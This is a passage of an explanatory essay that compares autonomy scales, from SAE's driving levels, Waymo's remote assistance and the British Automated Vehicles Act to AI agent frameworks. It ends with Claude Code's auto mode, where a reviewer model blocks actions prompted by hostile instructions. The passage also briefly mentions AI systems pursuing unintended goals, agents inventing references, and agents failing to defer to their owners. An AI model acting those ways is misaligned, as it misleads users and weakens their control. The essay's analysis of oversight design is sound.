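In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) uses data from the state regulator to count about 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, or 51,000 a day. Between July and September, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles there, 47.9% of them without a rider. A level 3 system could have driven those riderless miles only if somebody elsewhere had been ready to take over by remote control.

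Waymo does have a remote team, and its cars stopped for the team's help 161,824 times in the same three months, or roughly once every 200 miles. Whether this affects the level depends on what the team does. In an example from SAE International, a car stops because it cannot identify an object in its lane. A person looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. This is remote assistance, which is compatible with level 4 because the car still does all the driving. If the car relied on that person to take over the driving whenever the system failed, the system would be at level 3.

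The conditions in which Waymo's cars drive changed a lot in 2026, but its level stayed the same. According to Hubbard, the company stopped using motorways for more than two months and resumed at the end of July. Lambert reports that in October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five cities, including the coast south of Los Angeles. Where Waymo operates matters more than its level to somebody in Torrance who wants a taxi. Waymo could cover every city in the United States and still be at level 4 if it stayed out of the countryside.

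### How British law turns the scale into a yes-or-no question

A court deciding whether somebody drove carelessly first needs to know whether that person was driving, and six levels of automation are of little help with that. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, considered the problem for more than three years. Their 2022 joint report, *Automated Vehicles*, recommended a clear legal line between features that assist a driver and features that drive.

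The Commissions reasoned that people find it harder to stay alert when they passively watch a task than when they do it themselves, and that they have little reason to keep watching a machine that seldom makes mistakes. It would be unfair to tell people that the car drives itself and then prosecute them for missing a red light, and dangerous to rely on them to notice it. The Commissions therefore concluded that a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe even when nobody is monitoring the road or the car. Someone in the car may still have to respond to an alert, provided that it is clear and leaves enough time.

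Parliament adopted this approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers England, Wales and Scotland. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its makers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment, not a person, controls the vehicle, and that nobody monitors it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". A vehicle that needs such monitoring therefore fails the test, even if the person monitoring it is in a remote office.

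This puts the line roughly between levels 2 and 3, but the legal test differs from SAE's questions in two ways. First, SAE lets the manufacturer set the level according to what it intends the system to do, whereas the Act requires the government to authorise the vehicle. The government does this using safety principles that aim at a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. A badly made level 4 system would still be level 4 under SAE but would fail the legal test.

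SAE and the Act also differ on faults that trigger no alert. SAE expects the person in a level 3 car to notice a burst tyre. Under the Act, the person's duty to take over depends on an alert, so a manufacturer would have trouble showing that its system is safe if it relies on people to notice such faults unprompted.

Tesla's supervised system would fail the test, since its driver has to monitor the road in order to intervene. Drive Pilot could in principle have passed, because it let the driver stop monitoring the road. Waymo's taxis could also pass, as long as the remote team only answers the cars' requests and does not monitor each journey in order to intervene. Each would need authorisation first, and the government did not plan to bring the Act fully into effect until the second half of 2027.

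### Who is answerable on each side

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Under the Act, a person in the car who must be ready to take over is the "user-in-charge". If nobody in the car has to be ready, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The table shows what happens if the car runs a red light with the system on.

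| Kind of journey | Who answers for the red light | What the person in the car still answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance, however advanced | The driver | Everything a driver normally answers for |
| Self-driving with a user-in-charge | The authorised entity | Being fit to drive, insurance, children's seat belts, and taking over after an alert |
| Self-driving without a user-in-charge | The authorised entity, and the operator for any failure of oversight | Nothing to do with the driving |

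The regulator can fine the authorised entity, order it to correct the fault, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. An injured person does not have to work out who was to blame for the software, because under a 2018 Act the vehicle's insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

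The user-in-charge can become a driver again mid-journey. Suppose the car approaches roadworks and sounds an alert. If it hits a barrier while the person still has time to respond, the authorised entity is responsible for the driving. Once that time runs out, the person is responsible as a driver, even if they haven't taken control.

The law still recognises some degrees of automation. Besides distinguishing self-driving vehicles from others, it distinguishes journeys that need a user-in-charge from those that don't, which roughly matches SAE's distinction between levels 3 and 4. The distinction between levels 4 and 5 doesn't affect who is answerable. Parliament drew its line to allocate blame, which is a good reason to draw one but leaves open whether the vehicles on either side differ in kind.

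### The criticism that the levels mislead

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, who study technology and society, made the best-known case against the levels in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020). They argue that the numbers encourage people to imagine steady progress towards a car that can go anywhere without human help. This distracts from the people, roads and rules that every automated vehicle depends on, and from the question of where such vehicles would be useful.

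Waymo's figures support the part about people. Its cars are correctly rated Level 4 by SAE's definitions, but that rating doesn't account for the remote team that deals with more than 1,700 stops a day in California alone. Level 4 therefore doesn't mean that the cars need no human help.

Designers risk treating the next level as the next goal. A company with a good level 2 system may feel it should build a level 3 one, even though the driver would then have the new and awkward task of ceasing to pay attention and starting again within seconds. Engineers could just as well skip level 3, or widen the conditions in which a system works without changing its level. Car makers have also begun to advertise "level 2+" and even "level 2++", which SAE International's ban on fractional levels seems to rule out. Drivers could easily take the plus signs to mean that they can supervise less, when they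 must watch just as closely as at level 2.

A system's brand name may mislead buyers more than its level number does. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was deceptive. Buyers who knew what SAE's level 2 meant would have got a more accurate idea of their duties from that label than from the brand name. Under the British Act, ministers can reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles, and it is an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think that it can drive itself.

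SAE argues that the levels describe features and were never meant to rank progress. The 2021 edition supports this by describing the level numbers as nominal and insisting that the operational design domain be stated. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), SAE's report for the scale's tenth anniversary, describes how J3016 began by giving engineers a common terminology and later expanded to recognise human roles. On this account, the scale has already moved in the direction its critics want, and the new descriptions of 2026 move it further.

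The defence is convincing about what SAE intended, but less convincing about how the public reads the levels. SAE International's guiding principles for the 2021 edition include being useful to the media and in public discourse, as well as to engineers and lawyers. But few newspaper readers will consult a 41-page document to learn that level 4 is not meant to be better than level 3. Researchers who have since modelled scales for AI systems on SAE's levels face the same problem.

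It is fairer to give the level together with the conditions and the person's duty, so that a driver could act on it. For example, "Level 3" could become "drives itself in motorway traffic jams in clear weather, while the person in the driver's seat stays awake and takes over within ten seconds of an alert".

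## Rating an AI system by the role left to its user

SAE's levels cover one task, driving, whose parts are well known. A general AI system may be used for tasks as different as summarising a contract and writing a program, so nobody can list in advance all the jobs it might take over from a person. Some scales for such systems therefore describe what is left for the user to do.

### Tool and agent on the same scale

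*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), proposes a way to grade progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The paper takes SAE's levels as a model. It rates a system's capability separately from its autonomy, which has six levels named after the AI's role.

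| Level | Role of the AI | How the work is divided | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | The person does everything. | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1 | Tool | The person fully controls the task and leaves dull parts of it to the AI. | Checking grammar |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does a substantial part, but only when asked. | Summarising a set of documents |
| 3 | Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals and coordinate their goals. | Training against a chess program |
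| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does smaller parts. | Using AI to advance research on proteins |
| 5 | Agent | The AI works fully autonomously. | A personal assistant that works by itself, which did not yet exist in 2023 |

The two terms in Harari's claim, "tool" and "agent", are the names of levels 1 and 5 on this scale. Level 1 is close to Harari's July 2026 definition of a tool as something we fully control. A system at any of the three levels in between is neither a tool nor an agent. For example, a language model that summarises documents is at level 2. Its user doesn't fully control the work, because the model selects what to leave out, but it does nothing until the user asks. The labels alone are weak evidence, since Morris and colleagues could have chosen other names, and Harari could still draw a line between levels 1 and 2.

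Morris and colleagues also use the word "agent" more strictly than Harari does. They assume that a level 5 system behaves as people want without constant oversight and consults them when necessary. The mercenaries in Harari's story, who turned on the king who hired them, would not qualify. Yet Morris and colleagues also list misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals people did not intend, as a risk of level 5. A system that works alone and behaves badly therefore has no clear place on the scale.

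### Why more capability does not require more autonomy

Morris and colleagues rate capability by performance and generality. They measure performance against adults skilled in the task. An "emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. "Exceptional" systems rank above these, and "superhuman" ones outperform everybody. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance level, and is rated either narrow or general.

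In September 2023, *Levels of AGI* rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" because it was competent at short essays and simple programs but only emerging at most other tasks. AlphaGo, which Harari counts as an agent, is a narrow system at the second-highest level of performance, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Autonomy is rated separately. If a chess program used for training is a collaborator (level 3), then so is AlphaGo when a Go player trains against it, which puts it two levels below an agent.

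The two kinds of rating are connected because greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, meaning that people become able to use AI successfully in a new role. The paper predicted that consultants would become likely with expert narrow systems or emerging AGI, and agents only with exceptional AGI or better. A general system often needs a lower capability rating than a narrow one to unlock the same role, because its abilities are uneven and people can use even an emerging AGI for the few tasks at which it is already competent or expert.

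Designers and users can still choose less autonomy than a system is capable of, and they may have good reasons to. Morris and colleagues point out that even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, learners will need to practise, examiners will need to test them, and enthusiasts will want to drive for fun. A person may also have to drive if the sensors fail. Each role brings its own risks, such as loss of skills when people rely on AI as a tool, or mass unemployment when AI leads the work as an expert.

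The capability thresholds for unlocking each level of autonomy are forecasts, and the capability ratings behind them are rough. The framework includes no test for assigning these ratings and doesn't specify which tasks, or how many, a general system must master. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the framework for clearly separating autonomy from performance and generality, but finds that the link between levels and human percentiles still needs work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the framework, adds that existing tests don't cover all of human cognition or reliably compare AI with people.

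### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate the separation between capability and autonomy with an imagined agent that can browse the web, write documents, and run programs on a computer it shares with its user. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. Only the agent's autonomy changes across the five levels, which are named after the user's role, while the model, tools and request stay the same.

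At level 1, the user is an operator. The user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine. It summarises a report if asked and suggests how to complete lines of code when the user starts to analyse data. It may volunteer ideas but doesn't act on them without the user's approval.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator. In a research task, for example, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. The user gives the agent the reports to read and does the data analysis, and both add their findings to a shared document. When the agent cannot open a paywalled article, it tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its work.

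At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent does most of the planning and work, and asks the user which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can comment, pause the agent or ask it to redo a step, but cannot simply take over. If the user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis, the agent has to revise the plan.

At level 4, the user is an approver. Before the work starts, the user can list the actions that need permission, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It chooses the data itself and contacts the user only when it needs something like a password or a decision on a consequential step. Before writing the report, it proposes a bullet-point format and asks the user to confirm it. A level 3 agent might instead ask what kind of report the user wants.

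At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent finds the literature, downloads government data, writes the analysis code, draws the charts and polishes the report. If something blocks it, it tries another way. The user can read its activity log but cannot give it instructions while it works, and the only control is an emergency off switch.

The levels differ in how the user can affect the work, from doing it, to commenting on it, to permitting it, to stopping it. The agent is no more intelligent at level 5 than at level 1. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 probably outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors can build up with nobody to correct them. They allow exceptions for closed environments where mistakes cannot affect the outside world, and for information so complex that a person's involvement would make the result worse.

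The level names in the two scales are easy to confuse. Morris and colleagues name each level after the AI's role, so their consultant is an AI that advises a person, while Feng and colleagues use the user's role, so their consultant is a person who advises an AI. A company that advertises a "consultant-level" system could therefore mean nearly opposite things.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the user-based levels to help sort an organisation's own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. But the risk doesn't always rise much from one level to the next. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so. If the user always approves, the two agents are about equally risky.

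### How much of the program the model controls

A user who sees only the finished report may not know how the software produced it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define five levels by how much an AI model controls which steps the program carries out and in what order.

At the lowest level, the model is a "simple processor". The program prints whatever the model produces, such as a summary of an economic report, and the model has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model is a "router" that chooses between paths the programmers wrote, such as sending a question to a search engine or to a database.

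At the third level, the model chooses a function and its inputs, such as a web search and the search terms. At the fourth, a "multi-step agent" also decides what to do next and whether to continue. At the top, a "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control people give up to a system, the greater the risks to people, above all to their safety. They therefore oppose building agents at the top level and prefer systems that leave people some control.

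The ten levels of 1978 don't distinguish learned rules from handwritten ones, but Mitchell and colleagues grade only systems that use machine-learned models. Their scale therefore excludes the thermostat and a mortgage program with handwritten rules. A mortgage program that learned its rules from past loans is included, but it may rank low. If it only chooses between accepting and refusing, it is a router, even though the choice matters a great deal to the applicant.

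Their scale can also rank two agents in the opposite order from Feng and colleagues' scale. For example, one agent might write and run its own code to analyse economic data but consult its user throughout, while another searches the web all night with a fixed set of tools and cannot receive instructions. Their scale ranks the first agent higher because it has more control of the program, whereas Feng and colleagues' scale ranks the second higher because it is more independent of its user.

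The top level has an unclear boundary. Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels requires only that the model create and run new code, which would include many ordinary coding assistants. Elsewhere they define a fully autonomous agent as one that can do this "beyond predefined constraints". A coding assistant confined to an isolated test environment would meet the first definition but probably not the second. The ban they propose would cover far more software under the first definition.

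AI companies also differ over whether a system is an agent because it works independently of its user or because it controls how the program runs. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic instead describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition is closer to the approach of Feng and colleagues, and Anthropic's is closer to that of Mitchell and colleagues.

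### OpenAI's stages of capability

In July 2024 OpenAI presented its staff with five stages of progress towards AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them:

1. chatbots, which converse
2. reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. agents, which take actions
4. innovators, which help with invention
5. organisations, which can do the work of an entire organisation

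OpenAI's leaders believed at the time that they were at the first stage and close to the second. Gulf News' *OpenAI develops system to track progress toward human-level AI* adds that a reasoner would solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. An agent could act for its user for several days. OpenAI considered the list a work in progress.

The list ranks what AI can do, although its third stage sounds like a level of autonomy. An innovator could suggest a new drug and then wait for a scientist to ask another question. It would still rank three stages above a chatbot used in the same way, and one stage above an agent that works for days without supervision. The stages also don't have to come in order. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, can help scientists make discoveries but cannot hold a conversation.

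Axios wrote that neither OpenAI's levels nor Google's mention that AI might become autonomous. That is a fair description of OpenAI's list and Google DeepMind's performance levels, but Axios overlooked the separate autonomy scale that Morris and colleagues published in the same paper as the performance levels.

OpenAI uses "agent" for the third of its five stages, while Morris and colleagues use it for their highest level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues call a system at any of their five levels an agent. A claim that a system has "reached the agent level" therefore means little unless it names the scale.

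### Separate ratings for capability and permission

Employers often require people to get approval for things they could do alone. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work for the oil company ExxonMobil, apply this idea to AI agents. They give each system one rating for what it can do, from C1 to C5, and another for what it is allowed to do, from A1 to A5.

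| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Permission (A): what the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or return a result when called | Perform one limited task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Give advice, while people take all the actions |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person has defined | Carry out several steps under supervision |
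| 4 | Turn a goal into a plan and coordinate the tools for it | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Run an entire operation, monitor it and adapt | Make decisions within agreed policies, without supervision |

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets the highest permission level it could have. They then consider the risk, including whether people could reverse the system's actions and who would be accountable, and choose a permission level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

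An engineer asks one of ExxonMobil's systems to find and fix gaps in data from drilling sensors, and a supervising agent passes the work to specialised agents. One finds the gaps, another reads the logs to work out the cause, and a third starts a job that fills in the missing data. Each specialised agent is at C3, but the system as a whole is at C4 because it breaks a goal into parts and coordinates the agents to achieve it. It isn't at C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself and adapt.

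The system could therefore have a permission level of up to A4, but the company runs it at A3 because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data that depends on the same source, or introduce errors that nobody notices. At A3, a person watches the results, approves consequential actions and can step in. The company is willing to go as high as A3 because people can check the repaired data against reliable records and undo the repairs. It could also choose A2, where engineers would make the repairs on the system's advice. Moving between A2 and A3 would not change the C4 rating.

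Another ExxonMobil system, which helps engineers interpret reports from oil fields, is at C3 but may only give advice (A2), because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to correct once it is down a well. The right permission can also depend on where a system works. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, notes that a robot may be fit to work autonomously in a warehouse without being authorised to do the same in a care home.

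The pair of ratings is useful for judging Harari's worry about AIs turning on their users. If the systems' controls failed, a C4 system granted A3 autonomy could do more than a C3 system granted the same autonomy. Rating only the user's role would not distinguish the two.

The rule that capability limits permission is a weak point. It allows a C1 system no more than A1, where the system acts only when a person calls it. But a thermostat has very little capability and runs safely for years without anyone calling it. Zheng and colleagues also say that a less capable system may get more freedom if its task is tightly limited, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit.

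A3 also combines two safeguards. People may have to approve the system's actions, or the actions may go ahead without approval if people can reverse them or limit the damage. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates these because approving an action doesn't make it easier to undo. Sending a confidential file to the wrong customer is irreversible even if a manager approved it first.

### Products, AI users and changing roles

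A single product can have several levels. Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at level 1 and GitHub's Copilot agent at level 3, so the name "Copilot" doesn't indicate the user's role. The level also depends on the size of the task. In an example from *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), an agent may write a standard sorting program by itself but only assist with a lecture on algorithms that includes the program. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) therefore looks at who is responsible for each task and doesn't treat different divisions of responsibility as different kinds of system. As on the 1978 scale, a rating has to specify the task and the mode.

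Whoever rates a system should also state whose role the rating describes, because the user may be another AI. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user. If the two exchange many questions and share the work, the medical agent might be at level 2, even though the person may see only the final answer. To find out how much control the person has, we would have to rate the chatbot and the medical agent together as one system.

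The user's role can also change during a task. A level 4 agent may ask for approval so often that its user starts clicking "yes" without reading the requests. The design is still level 4, but the user has become little more than an observer. Users may also be unsure what their role is. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some people were wrong about when they had to take over from an agent. Some hesitated to give instructions because they didn't know how far the agent would go.

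Even when everyone keeps to their roles, a level on one scale may not match a single level on another. Feng and colleagues' level 4 agent is at level 5 on the 1978 scale when it asks permission to log in to a website, and at about level 7 when it chooses a dataset and records the choice in its log. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) links each of its levels to a range on the 1978 scale because systems that share one of its levels can fall at different points on the older scale.

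Some proposals let a system's permission change over time. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proposes a framework for AI in finance in which an agent can gain authority only through formal approval but can lose it immediately after a violation. The paper describes a five-level scale as a simplification for executives and recommends a profile of several ratings instead. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent got a new tool or working environment, because either could change how the agent deals with its user.

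Feng and colleagues suggest checking an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation" before issuing a certificate. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. If not, a user gives approvals, then advice, then more direct help, until the agent reaches the required success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This test partly undoes the separation of autonomy from capability. A poor research agent that gave its user only an off switch would be at level 5 by design, but it would fail the first round because its reports are bad, and it could not accept help in later rounds. A better model in the same software could pass in the first round, although the user's role would be the same.

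## Rating a system on several dimensions at once

ExxonMobil's engineers give each system two ratings because capability and permission can differ. Other researchers use four or five, partly because autonomy itself mixes several things. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of factory robots. Many work for long periods without an operator, but they never leave the factory and affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but say they have no agency.

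A rating of autonomy alone would put such a robot above an AI research assistant that asks its user for advice several times an hour. The ranking is correct, but it could mislead a manager who wants to know which of the two could do more damage outside the building, or which could take on a second job. A profile gives one system a separate rating for each of these questions.

### Four dimensions

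In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind rate systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and found the first three properties in all of them. They added generality, which is not explicit in every definition, because it helps forecast how much impact a system could have.

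Efficacy, a system's ability to perceive and change its environment, has its own matrix. The other three dimensions have simple levels from 0 to 5.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Has no goal | Can do no task in any field |
| 1 | Does one automated task, with direct oversight of everything else | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
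| 2 | Does a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several fields that need different abilities, such as language and logic |
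| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Works in most fields of human thought |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also sets goals of its own without limit and interprets vague ones | Does every cognitive task that people do |

The autonomy levels are adapted from SAE's levels for cars. Goal complexity ranges from simple goals, such as switching off a light, to complex ones, such as choosing the right interest rate for a country. Trade-offs also make a goal more complex, as when a drone has to search as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that the number of steps needed to reach a goal could serve as a rough measure of its complexity.

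The dimensions call for different precautions, which is a good reason not to merge them. A system's autonomy affects how closely people should monitor it, and its efficacy affects how much safety testing it needs. Goal complexity determines how hard the work is to check. Anyone can compare a machine's summary with a person's, but a long-term plan with many trade-offs is much harder to judge. Generality affects whether rules for one industry are enough.

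### How the efficacy matrix works

A system's efficacy depends on how much it can change its environment and on the kind of environment. In a simulated environment, such as a computer game, the system stays within fixed boundaries, and people can often reset everything. In a mediated environment, it affects the outside world only through people, such as a doctor who acts on its advice. In a physical environment, it moves or changes objects itself, and the results may be irreversible.

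| Environment | No impact, only observation | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Constrained impact is local and usually temporary. Intermediate impact is substantial and lasting, and comprehensive impact approaches full control. A medical AI with intermediate impact would be at E.3 if it only recommended treatments to a doctor, and at E.4 if it gave them to patients through a connected device.

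Except for systems that only observe, a system's level in the matrix equals the points for its degree of impact (1, 2 or 3) plus the points for its environment (0, 1 or 2). E.3 therefore covers three very different cases: near-total control of a simulation, substantial influence through people, and small changes to physical things. A thermostat that can only switch a boiler on and off would be at E.3, the same level as a program that controls an entire virtual world.

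Adding the values assumes that moving from a simulated to a mediated environment matters exactly as much as moving from constrained to intermediate impact. An ordinal scale doesn't justify this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the values as rough guides. They say the weights may need to change for particular uses, and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

The lines between degrees of impact are also partly a convention. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using empowerment to draw them, a measure Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. Empowerment is a system's capacity to influence what it will later observe. If the system observes the same thing whatever it does, its empowerment is zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, impact is constrained below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 up to 0.67, and comprehensive at 0.67 or above.

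These cut-points divide the scale into thirds, and nothing special happens at 0.33. Systems at 0.32 and 0.34 would have different levels despite being almost identical, while systems at 0.34 and 0.66 would share a level.

### Profiles of four systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel applied the framework to four systems as they were in 2025 or earlier. One was ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools. Another was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic that could use tools such as a web browser.

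| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo's car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chose its moves alone, but people had to start and end its games and deal with technical problems. It affected only a simulated Go board and pursued one goal, winning, through a long series of moves. ChatGPT-3.5 was less autonomous because a person had to begin each task and check the answer. But it was much more general, since it could translate, give advice and write code.

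Claude 3.5 Sonnet could carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. It worked mainly through people but could also operate a computer. Waymo's car has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four because it drives itself among real people and vehicles. Its goal complexity is high because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort, but it can only drive.

These scores are judgements, and some are open to dispute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit AlphaGo with complete mastery of its small domain, which seems to fit E.3, comprehensive impact in a simulated environment, but they gave it E.1 because it could not change the rules of Go. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at GC.3, the level for systems that split complex goals into subgoals, but noted that it could not reason well enough to do this when a goal was complex enough.

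A profile also becomes outdated when a system changes. If a company gives a chatbot a browser or long-term memory, its efficacy or goal complexity may rise even though the underlying model is the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend regularly reassessing deployed systems.

### Other lists of dimensions

Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers and compiles the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest. Nobody has specified the steps, so the system has to work out how to reach the goal. Chan and colleagues call this underspecification.

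*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) uses five dimensions, each with a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. The table roughly matches up the three lists.

| What the dimension concerns | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without people | Directness of impact | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Affecting an environment | Directness of impact | Efficacy | Environmental interaction |
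| Pursuing goals | Goal-directedness, long-term planning | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behaviour |
| Other matters | Underspecification | Generality | Learning and adaptation, temporal coherence |

On each list, a system is more of an agent if it affects its environment with less human involvement and pursues goals that take more planning. Although these are matters of degree, Bent counts a system as an agent at all only if it has a lasting effect on its environment, pursues goals through several planned steps, and keeps track of the environment's state. Simple chatbots don't meet these conditions, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated one on all their dimensions.

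Only Bent rates learning, which Harari mentioned at Davos and which distinguishes many AI systems from the Mark 24 torpedo. Bent rates an example AI personal assistant, which keeps a calendar and makes travel plans, as intermediate on everything except learning, where it reaches only the threshold level. Its learning score is low because Bent rates how well a system keeps improving, not how much it learned before its release. A standard robot vacuum cleaner matches the assistant on autonomy and on temporal coherence, the ability to remember and stay consistent over time.

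Lassiter and Bent have since collected tests for all five dimensions. One is the Tool Dexterity Index, by AlShikh and colleagues, which gives an agent 1 point for using a tool in the best way and subtracts 1 point for misusing it or half a point for ignoring a better tool. It then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use tools. Such a test is more precise than a judgement, but it still depends on a convention, in this case that ignoring a better tool is half as bad as misusing one.

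### One coding agent on four scales

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. According to the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's documentation, the agent in manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions instead and blocks any that go beyond the user's request or appear to result from hostile instructions in something the agent has read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several paid plans would start in auto mode from 14 August.

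Suppose an online shop charges tax twice, and its owner asks the agent to fix the program. In auto mode, the agent finds the fault, rewrites the code, tests it and reports what it did. The decision being rated is which change to make to the code.

| Scale | What it asks | Rating in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of 1978 | Who decides and acts, and what does the person learn? | 7 out of 10 |
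| Feng and colleagues | What role does the user have? | 4 out of 5 |
| Mirsky | How independent is the system, and can it tell when to hand over? | 2, on a scale from 0 to 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Four separate questions | A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.3 |

On the ten-level scale, the agent is at level 7 because it makes the change without approval and then informs the owner. The reviewer doesn't lower this rating, because the level depends on whether a person approves, and the reviewer is a program. If the reviewer blocks an action and the agent asks the owner for permission, that action is at level 5.

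On Feng and colleagues' scale, the owner is an approver (level 4), because the agent needs a person only when something blocks it. The owner can also interrupt the agent or edit the code directly, which is closer to a collaborator's role (level 2). Level 4 describes only what the agent requires of the owner.

The third rating needs more explanation. Reuth Mirsky adapted the driving levels to AI systems that work with people, and Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, gives an example for each:

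- L0, no autonomy: a robot arm repeats its programmed movements even if the part it should pick up is missing.
- L1, support: a grammar checker suggests corrections.
- L2, occasional autonomy: a robot vacuum cleans a room alone but needs help with new obstacles.
- L3, limited autonomy: a surgical robot stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.
- L4, full autonomy under constraints: a warehouse robot manages the stock inside a fence, and supervisors can override it.
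- L5, full autonomy: a system runs a farm from planting to harvest without human oversight.

An L3 system must be able to decide when to return control to a person, and getting stuck and waiting for help does not count. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) put the AI agents they studied at L2. The agents sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner.

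Claude Code does sometimes return control. Anthropic says it goes back to manual approval after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. But the reviewer checks for harmful or unauthorised actions, not for tasks that are too difficult for the agent. If the agent misapplied the tax rules and wrote a wrong correction, the reviewer might not block it. L2 is therefore the safer rating unless tests show that the agent reliably detects when a task is too difficult for it.

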